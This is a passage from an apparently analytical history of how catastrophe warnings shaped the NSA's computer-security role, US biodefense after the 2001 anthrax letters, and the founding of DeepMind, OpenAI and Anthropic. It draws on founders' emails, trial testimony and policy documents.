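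In 1980 two screenwriters asked Ware whether a teenager could break into the North American air defense command's computer by telephone. Ware said he could, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. The screenwriters' film, *WarGames*, came out in June 1983. Reagan watched it on 4 June, and four days later he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a break-in was possible. The question went to Donald Latham, a former NSA employee who was now the Pentagon's liaison with the agency. A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think".

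Kaplan says the president's question set off the memos and meetings that led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) in September 1984. A draft from September 1983, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), suggests a less dramatic origin. According to an attached CIA note, a National Security Council official had convened a working group, which first met on 29 August, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The note doesn't mention the film or Reagan's question. It does report that adding computers to the NSA's draft greatly widened its scope, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

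The government had begun to act on computer security before the film came out, though the film may have hurried the revision or helped get computers into it. Late in Jimmy Carter's presidency, the Pentagon ordered the creation of a Computer Security Center under the NSA's director. In 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called federal computer systems highly vulnerable to fraud and abuse.

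The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out the policy and the NSA's director its "national manager". The director could look for weaknesses in government systems, approve security standards and equipment, and review other agencies' security budgets every year. The NSA gained influence over their security spending, though the directive gave it no new budget. A committee chaired by whoever held Latham's post would set detailed policy.

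Kaplan overstates the directive when he writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer server and network in the country. The government could only encourage, advise and assist private companies, and the NSA needed permission from the head of another department to examine that department's facilities. The 1983 draft had let the NSA's director decide which computer security standards the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, could issue. The final version gave that decision to a group of senior officials from several departments.

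### Congress gives civilian computers to a civilian agency

In June 1985, in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, Warren Reed gave a House subcommittee the GAO's assessment that the directive was a step in the right direction. The subcommittee had complained the year before that the civilian agencies responsible for computer security were not leading. But ten of the new committee's 22 members came from the Defense Department, and Reed warned that this could cause trouble, given the tradition that the military should not interfere unnecessarily in civilian agencies' work.

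He also worried about a new category in the directive, "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. Nobody had defined the category, and Reed thought it could cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials or the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which applied to computer systems across the federal government. His successor withdrew it the following March.

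By then Congress was working on a bill to replace the arrangement. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition to the NSA's role. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an account by the privacy organization EPIC, Congress thought it inappropriate for a military intelligence agency to control unclassified information. In February 1987 GAO testified that the bill had much the same purpose as NSDD-145 and could still make full use of the NSA's skills, but gave a civilian agency final authority.

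The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) became law in January 1988 and made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for setting standards for most civilian federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines where it judged them suitable. Agencies had to train their staff and write security plans, which they sent to both the bureau and the NSA for comment. The NSA also got at least one seat on a new advisory board. The law did not cover classified or military systems.

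Congress agreed that the danger was real but rejected the NSA as the agency to address it in civilian systems. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) noted that the government already had more than 17,000 medium and large computers and expected to have almost 500,000 small ones by 1990.

In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive that focused on systems handling classified or military information. A privacy advocate requested a copy that September, and the National Security Council (1992) took until April 1992 to release part of the text.

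### Why the defenders also attack

The NSA could break into foreign communications long before anyone proposed that it protect civilian computers. By 1980, Kaplan reports, American spies had penetrated Soviet military communications so thoroughly that they could have inserted false information or shut off orders. Some NSA analysts then worried that the Soviets could do the same to the United States. Latham could answer Reagan's question quickly because he knew what American eavesdroppers could do. So the American ability to attack networks came before the warning and contributed to it.

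Defense and attack require much of the same knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the manufacturer for repair, or keep it secret and use it to break in. The NSA does both jobs, so reporting a flaw loses it a way into foreign computers that run the same program, while keeping the flaw secret leaves American computers exposed. Kaplan says NSA managers were reluctant to repair flaws for this reason. For much of the agency's history, its eavesdroppers and its security testers worked in different buildings, and the eavesdroppers did not help fix the weaknesses they found. The NSA's skill at breaking in was the best argument for letting it protect civilian computers, but it also gave the agency a reason to leave some of them unprotected.

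Testing a defense also means attacking it. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which NSA employees played hostile hackers. They broke into Pentagon networks within days, using tools anyone could get. This was more persuasive than a film because the military computers were real, but the exercise's attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines were only simulated.

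In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks. It gave the new authority to a military commander rather than to the NSA's director, although NSA hackers had demonstrated the networks' weaknesses in the Eligible Receiver exercise. The exercise was one reason for the task force. Another was a break-in that February, when two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice got into hundreds of military computers, and officials for a time suspected Iraq. By 2001 the task force was responsible for carrying out attacks as well as for defense, and its name had changed from Computer Network Defense to Computer Network Operations.

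Cyber Command followed a real breach. In 2008 malicious software, apparently carried on a flash drive, reached classified military networks. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, later called the operation to remove it a turning point in American cyberdefense. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the command created in June 2009, and the NSA's director also took charge of it. By Kaplan's figures, its annual budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in its first three years, and its attack teams grew from 900 people to 4,000. The director now led an agency that spied on foreign networks and a command that could damage them, and also had duties to defend American networks.

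### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and they arrived just after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September. President George W. Bush and his advisers thought terrorists had begun using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney started traveling with a full protective suit. The fear that al-Qaeda might use germs had some basis, because the group did have a small anthrax project.

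The fear also helped make the case for invading Iraq in March 2003, on the false claim that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to terrorists. But Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and other senior officials had pressed for an attack on Iraq immediately after 11 September, before anyone knew about the anthrax letters.

Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to about $4 billion in 2002 and stayed at several billion dollars a year. Much of the money bought vaccines and drugs or went to state health departments. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a civilian research agency, increased its biodefense spending from around $50 million in 2001 to roughly $1.5 billion by 2003. A 2002 law also gave the FBI new authority. It required laboratories to register if they possessed certain dangerous germs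 and toxins, and the bureau checked the background of anyone who would handle them.

More laboratories took up the work. Congressional auditors reported in 2007 that the number of laboratories with the highest level of containment had grown from five before the attacks to fifteen, including at least one still being planned. They could not give a total for the next level down because no federal agency was responsible for counting those laboratories. In 2008 a commission created by Congress reported that nearly 15,000 people at about 400 research facilities were authorized to handle the listed germs and toxins. No reliable earlier figure exists for comparison, because before 2002 laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received the materials.

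In August 2008 the FBI announced that the 2001 anthrax attacks had been carried out by Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators thought he had acted alone, partly to revive support for a troubled vaccine program. He had killed himself in July, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

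If the FBI was right, the government had responded to an attack by one of its own researchers by giving many more people access to dangerous germs. Suppose that each year one in 200,000 authorized people would use that access to attack. Increasing their number from 3,000 to 15,000 would then raise the average rate from about one attack every 67 years to about one every 13 years. To cancel the increase, background checks would have to stop four out of five of these attackers. Ivins already had a security clearance, so such checks might miss them. A larger program could still save lives overall if its vaccines and drugs protected people from foreign attacks or natural epidemics, which this calculation leaves out.

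### What would count against the theory

Securitization theory risks explaining every outcome. If an agency gains power after a warning, a theorist can conclude that the warning succeeded, and if it doesn't, that the audience was not convinced. A stronger, testable claim is that warnings of catastrophe tend to move money and authority to security agencies. Warnings that officials ignore or that lead to ordinary civilian regulation would count against it.

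Warnings about computer security did not always give security agencies more power. In 1967 Ware, an expert, made a sound argument for security, but ARPANET's designers ignored him because security would have slowed them down. The Computer Security Act is a better counterexample, because Congress believed the warning and still took authority away from the NSA.

Estonia's NATO allies accepted only part of its warning about cyberattacks. In April and May 2007, attackers flooded the websites of the Estonian government, news media and two largest banks with traffic until they failed. Officials compared this to war and blamed Russia. According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, the allies did not accept that NATO's promise of mutual defense applied. Nobody had proved that the Russian government was responsible, and the attackers had not damaged power or transport. NATO did send experts, and over the next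 year the warning led it to adopt a cyber defense policy and support a new center in Tallinn.

Biodefense only partly fits the claim that declared threats gave power to security agencies. The FBI gained control over who could handle dangerous germs, but a large share of the new money went to civilian scientists and health officials. Fear of terrorism therefore increased funding outside the military and intelligence agencies too.

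Attack programs can also grow without much public alarm. Kaplan says that computer security faded from public view after 11 September 2001, while the Bush administration was secretly adding network attacks to its war plans. The public warnings of the 1990s explain that work poorly. Officials may have been warning one another in private, but commanders also wanted a useful weapon.

### When the threat is real

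The obvious objection is that these agencies grew because the country needed protecting, and that a government that ignored the threats would have been negligent. Soviet spies were intercepting American communications, intruders got into military computers, and the anthrax killed people. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* criticizes advocates for relying on imaginary catastrophes to prompt action, but it notes that recent government documents were concerned with the theft of companies' intellectual property and government secrets.

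A real threat justifies a response, but it doesn't settle who should respond or how much they should spend. Between 1984 and 1988, final authority over security standards for civilian government computers moved from the Defense Department to the Commerce Department, which ran the Bureau of Standards, even though the danger to those computers remained. The change came from a political judgment about the military's proper role. The threat better justifies the growth of Cyber Command, since foreign governments had started building similar units. Kaplan counts more than twenty countries with such units by the middle of Barack Obama's presidency, though some may have been responding to American capabilities, as in the security dilemma.

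The biodefense response also fitted the threat officials first perceived better than the one the FBI eventually found. In 2001 officials had good reason to prepare for foreign terrorists. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a government scientist had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which had helped start the expansion of biodefense. That gave officials a strong reason to worry about insiders as well, and in 2010 Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous germs. But spending stayed at several billion dollars a year, which an agency could defend by pointing to natural epidemics and to enemies who had not yet attacked.

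### Protection and the feared capability

How much these warnings helped create what people feared depends on how the agencies spent the money. Staff training, better encryption and prompt software fixes make networks safer without giving anyone a new way to break in. Stockpiling secret software flaws or training a team to attack foreign power stations adds to an agency's ability to attack. In biodefense, hospital beds, antibiotics and disease monitoring are purely protective, but making a germ more dangerous in order to study the threat creates a new danger.

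The 1972 treaty allows work with germs for protective purposes, but people can disagree about which work is protective. In the late 1990s the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled it with harmless material, and tested how well it would work. Before the anthrax letters were sent, the Defense Intelligence Agency was also planning to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might resist the American vaccine. American officials described both projects as defensive, but a foreign government that learned of them could reasonably have wondered whether they were. The letters cannot have caused either project, since both came first.

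Even ordinary vaccine research requires the pathogen it is meant to protect people from. Scientists test an anthrax vaccine by exposing vaccinated animals to live spores, so someone has to grow them. The FBI traced the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters to a flask that Ivins kept at Fort Detrick for testing vaccines.

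## How warnings about AI figured in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, the London company that set out in 2010 to build AGI and that Google bought in 2014. In 2011 an interviewer asked him whether people should find out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected abstract study of its safety to be "very shaky".

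In the same interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. He put the chance of human-level AI existing by 2028 at 50 percent.

### Legg's case for building

Legg held these views before he co-founded DeepMind. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London in October 2009, which ended with a slide on what might happen in the early 2020s.

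That year Legg also criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became MIRI. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aimed at a provably correct design, could be safe. Legg thought relying on a single effort would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organization that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background, and once a team was making clear progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

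Legg thought safety researchers needed a real design to work on. He did not name a worse builder he had to beat, so this is not quite better-us-than-them reasoning. In 2011 he said that too few people were aware of the risk, but that more awareness might be a "double edged sword", because large companies and governments could secretly panic and start an arms race.

### The Singularity Summit, Thiel and Tallinn

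Yudkowsky's institute had started out hoping to build AGI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in those years the safety movement had close ties to people who expected technology to bring a utopia. The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, attracted both people excited about AGI and people who feared it.

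The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for the conference. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, records that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel there and won his backing. Alton also writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

The introduction probably mattered a good deal, because AGI was hard to sell in 2010. McDowell (2026) quotes Hassabis's recollection of his pitch to venture capitalists: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said people were confused. Unlike a founder with an ordinary product, Hassabis had few other investors to try.

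Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. *Book review*, a discussion of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, says that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and mainstream. A description quoted in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) says that his foundation exists to advance technological progress. The conference therefore looks like a case of Bostrom's attention hazard, in which people who thought AGI was important brought it to the attention of someone who could fund it. But it is impossible to say how much of Thiel's interest came from the warnings and how much from the promises he heard there.

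Jaan Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, is a clearer case of a worried investor. He did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He wanted his money to replace money from people who didn't care about the danger, but a 1 percent owner can't decide how fast a company works or who buys it. *Book review* says that DeepMind's growing money troubles led to its sale to Google.

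Some people in Yudkowsky's circle worried early on that investments like these would multiply. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a $15 million investment in Vicarious, another AGI company, by Thiel's firm Founders Fund and the philanthropic fund Good Ventures. In the post's hypothetical, this leads to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, and a third of the money pays for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on making AI more capable. The numbers were invented and turned out to be far too low.

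The people who warned about AI gave DeepMind introductions, some money, and contact with others who took AGI seriously, but not its research methods. Yudkowsky's institute wanted a design that could be proved safe, while DeepMind and later OpenAI trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples or from trial and error, on more and more computers. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017, thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. If they were right, the technology would have been available even if no one had warned about AI, but there might not have been a funded company openly aiming at AGI in 2010.

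### Musk's warnings and his quarrel with Page

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much cleverer than people might escape human control. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August. Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, recommended it in a February 2015 blog post. He wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

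Before Musk helped start an AI lab, he funded safety research and warned the government. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, held by the Future of Life Institute, a new organization concerned with catastrophic risks. That month he gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He testified in 2026 that he had also warned President Obama, but that AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Obama could not yet see the danger, much as officials in 1939 could not see how a laboratory experiment could lead to a bomb.

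Musk gave this testimony in the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in 2024. He told the jury that he and Google co-founder Larry Page had been close friends who talked for hours about AI safety. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page, he said, answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said this was why OpenAI existed, and that an open-source nonprofit was the opposite of Google.

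This story calls for caution because Musk told it more than ten years later, in a case in which it helped him argue that OpenAI was supposed to be a charity. The lawyers disputed how much AI safety had mattered to him, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. His emails from the time support a milder version. In April 2016 he wrote to an aide that the wise course was to make sure no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." But the quarrel with Page can explain only why Musk joined, because it was Altman who proposed the new laboratory to him.

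### Altman's email of May 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the staff would be paid like people at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

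No other document from the founding states better-us-than-them reasoning so plainly. Altman's premises were that someone will build the technology whatever the warners do, and that it matters who builds it first. He offered no evidence for either. He didn't mention any recent achievement by Google or explain why Google would handle AGI badly, presumably because he knew Musk already thought it would. He also didn't ask whether a second project would speed up the first.

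A month later he sent a plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He would start with seven to ten people. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five governors, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide. In a November email that OpenAI has published, he added that the laboratory would need the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity.

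The June plan also dealt with a public letter about regulation that Altman and Musk had evidently discussed. Altman advised waiting until the project was going and then releasing the letter with a message that began "now that we are doing this". Musk agreed to everything. Two people who wanted to warn the public about AI thus put the warning off until they had begun to build it. Altman expected that more people would support the letter then, and he may have been right, but the two men would also be calling for regulation of their own project.

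### Recruiting with a mission

OpenAI needed researchers whom richer companies also wanted. On the morning of its launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". The founding staff had accepted salaries of $175,000, and the day after the launch OpenAI gave each of them another $100,000 a year. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

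The sense of danger helped OpenAI recruit people despite offering lower pay. Altman reported that his recruits welcomed the challenge of DeepMind's offers, since DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk had written that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Two years later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said that OpenAI lost candidates almost only over pay. Belfield's argument about the physicists rested partly on the premise that alarmed experts supply labor that a program could not otherwise get. OpenAI's founders were using the same effect deliberately, though the recruits also got to work with some of the best people in their field and were financially comfortable.

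Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). Some of the money came from people worried about AI, including a $30 million grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, according to Timelines Wiki.

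### Whether the fear of Google was accurate

After OpenAI was founded, Musk's emails were more about DeepMind than about machines escaping control. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", much the same principle that Air Force analysts had followed during the missile gap.

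Unlike the supposed Soviet missile lead of 1960, Google's lead in AI was real. At the trial Musk said that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was exaggerating, but not wildly. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 of the graphics chips used for training, while OpenAI had 600. DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. Google submitted 83 papers to one leading conference in early 2018, while the top universities submitted between 20 and 30 each.

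Google was not close to AGI, however. Sutskever had told Musk at the time that nobody could build AGI because the key ideas were missing, though one outcome can't refute a forecast of a little over 10 percent. Google was also slow on the approach that worked best. *Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much larger models and more data could help, and fell behind for a while. In January 2018 Musk had said OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up.

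The fear that mattered most was about what DeepMind would do with AGI, but there is little evidence for it. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a similar claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". These accusations come from people who worked for a competitor. However, one of DeepMind's founders had publicly called AI the greatest risk of the century. If Musk was right about Page, DeepMind's owner was more of a danger than its founders.

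Musk soon came under the same suspicion. In negotiations over a for-profit company, he wanted to start with a majority of the shares and control of the board. Sutskever and Brockman told him that it made no sense to found OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship and then create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. People who agree that the technology must not fall into the wrong hands may disagree about who should control it, and the argument for building it first can then lead to another company each time they fall out. Some of OpenAI's own staff later left and founded Anthropic.

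By the summer of 2017 Musk was also worried about China. In July he sent his colleagues a news story about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project", with two question marks for the date. The founders were therefore considering government support early on, but it played no part in the founding of OpenAI.

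### Whether OpenAI slowed Google or spurred it

OpenAI could have slowed Google by hiring away its people. Sutskever came from Google, and Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. But Google had the resources to replace most of the others it lost, and it countered OpenAI's first offers with higher ones.

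At first OpenAI also published its work, which Google could use. In July 2017 Sutskever proudly told Musk that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm for a well-known result in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles. In January 2018 Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

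Musk forwarded this and said that Karpathy was exactly right. He thought OpenAI could hope to rival Google only by joining Tesla, and that even then its chance of being a counterweight was small, though not zero. In the inequality for building first, $p \times b \times H > C$, $b$ is the share of the danger that the warners' own program removes. Musk, who had paid for much of that program, was in effect estimating that $b$ was small. If $p$ was 0.5 and $b$ was 0.05, the harm from a Google monopoly would have to be more than forty times the harm done by OpenAI's own contribution to the race. Someone who feared extinction under Google and expected safety under OpenAI could still accept that, but someone who thought that either company might lose control of AGI could not.

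OpenAI's clearest effect on Google came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Timelines Wiki calls this the likely trigger of an "arms race" of AI products, including Google's Bard and Gemini. Google's progress later made OpenAI declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. By the time ChatGPT came out, Musk had been gone for years and OpenAI had taken investors' money, so ChatGPT is better evidence of what OpenAI became than of what its founders intended in 2015. Still, they had set out to compete with Google, and a successful competitor usually makes its rival hurry. There is no comparable sign that Google held anything back because OpenAI existed.

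Brockman did think that OpenAI had influenced DeepMind in another way. In 2018 he wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". This was a rival's guess about Hassabis's motives, but if he was right, the two companies were competing to look careful as well as to be first, and that competition may have done some good.

### Ambition and money

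The founders acted out of ambition as well as fear. Hassabis presented DeepMind to investors as a way to solve intelligence and then everything else, a plan that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Altman similarly says in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* that OpenAI pursued AGI from the beginning, when people in the field thought that was impossibly crazy. Researchers who already wanted to build AGI had an extra reason to do so if they believed that someone worse would otherwise build it first.

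Musk told the jury that his co-founders had wanted to "get rich", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). That is a weak explanation of what they did in 2015, when they set up a nonprofit and its staff turned down better offers, but it fits 2017 better. In their September email that year, Sutskever and Brockman admitted letting the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The same explanation applies to Musk, who by Brockman's account insisted on 50 to 60 percent of the shares.

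The need for computers had the same effect. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected spending to grow exponentially after that. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Some were willing to donate, he wrote, but there was a "very large appetite" for investing. So the claim that AGI was near, which had been half of the warning, signaled to investors that AGI was feasible, and most of them wanted a share of the profits.

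The emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are more useful to historians than the verdict, which did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

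### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman claimed that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. These records support, to a limited extent, the part of his claim about DeepMind. Yudkowsky's conference brought Hassabis together with Thiel when money for AGI was scarce. But Thiel had his own reasons for investing, and DeepMind later raised money without him.

The claim that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word. Altman had been reading about the danger before he wrote to Musk, but he did not mention Yudkowsky in his emails of May and June 2015 proposing the laboratory. Bostrom, Musk and Google's purchase of DeepMind could each have drawn his attention to AGI that year. Yudkowsky may have been critical to how Altman came to think about AGI, even if somebody would have founded a rival to DeepMind without Yudkowsky's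 influence.

The ranking is the least believable part. If Sutskever and Karpathy were right that progress came mainly from faster computers, the engineers who made the chips and Sutskever both did more to speed up AGI than any writer.

In March 2023, the month after Altman's post, Yudkowsky responded to the companies by calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large AI models. Nobody can fairly accuse him of having wanted the race, but he may have helped start it. The best evidence that he did is an introduction at a conference in 2010. At the time, he was trying to get people to take AGI seriously, and one of the people who did was looking for an investor.

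## Building AI in order to make it safer: Anthropic and later companies

The researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 already knew how to build large language models, so they could compete with OpenAI after falling out with its leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research.

### The founding argument

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of AI depends on how its builders train, test and restrain it. Because many groups can build powerful AI, he argues, a careful company could reduce the total risk by influencing the others. It would publish safety methods for them to use and attract talented people by behaving responsibly, so that rivals had to do the same to compete for them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over.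 He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. That would distinguish it from better-us-than-them reasoning, in which it matters who comes first. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and Semafor reported that in January 2026 he argued that democracies had to move fast to outpace them. Anthropic's case therefore also relies on better-us-than-them reasoning.

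A careful company could reduce the overall risk by influencing its competitors only a little. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 percent. Adding a fifth, more careful company with a 5 percent chance raises the total to about 38 percent. If its example lowers each of the others to 8 percent, the total falls to about 32 percent. If the extra competition makes them hurry and each rises to 12 percent, the total is about 43 percent. Amodei thinks a company has more influence when it leads, but admits that leading also accelerates the field.

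For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. *Others would build powerful AI about as soon without these people.* Evidence that they brought it forward by years would count against this.
2. *Safety researchers need the most capable models.* This would be wrong if outsiders could develop the useful methods on older or smaller ones.
3. *Other companies follow a careful leader.* They might instead copy its products and ignore its precautions, or take precautions for reasons of their own.
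4. *The leader stays careful when that is expensive.* A company that drops its promises as competition grows is evidence against this.
5. *The added safety outweighs the added competition.* It does not if rivals speed up more than they improve.

### The founders' work on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei's work on large models grew partly out of safety research. In 2017 one of his teams at OpenAI had people compare pairs of a program's attempts at a task, then trained the program towards the kind they preferred. The team began by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values, so he joined Alec Radford, the developer of the first GPT, in building larger models.

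After GPT-2, Hao reports, Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its language models larger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. An enlarged GPT-2 had already helped persuade Bill Gates to accept Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion.

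In January 2020 Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published *scaling laws*, formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing grow. They found that the error $L$ fell with the computing $C$ roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05},$$

so that ten times as much computing cut the error by about 11 percent. A company could now predict much of what a larger model would gain before paying for it. This was a strong feasibility signal. GPT-3, which came out later that year with 175 billion parameters, made it stronger.

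Researchers at other companies responded to GPT-3 before their executives did. Hao writes that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it, but that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing for one giant model and Meta's leaders were not interested. Google and Meta changed course after ChatGPT. This makes the founders' claim that someone else would soon have done the same doubtful for 2020, when other companies had the money but chose not to spend it. OpenAI also weakened the plan to use a lead for safety by publishing its work, because competitors could read how it had got ahead.

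### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

This is good evidence that the company was willing to give something up, since it might have had the first popular chatbot and the customers and investment that followed. But its restraint postponed the boom by about half a year at most, because OpenAI had no reason to wait. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sold while Anthropic held back, was based partly on work Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI on the GPT-3 line of models and training from human feedback.

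### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards to handle. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The two later frameworks are some of the best evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example, though each company wrote its own rules and could change them.

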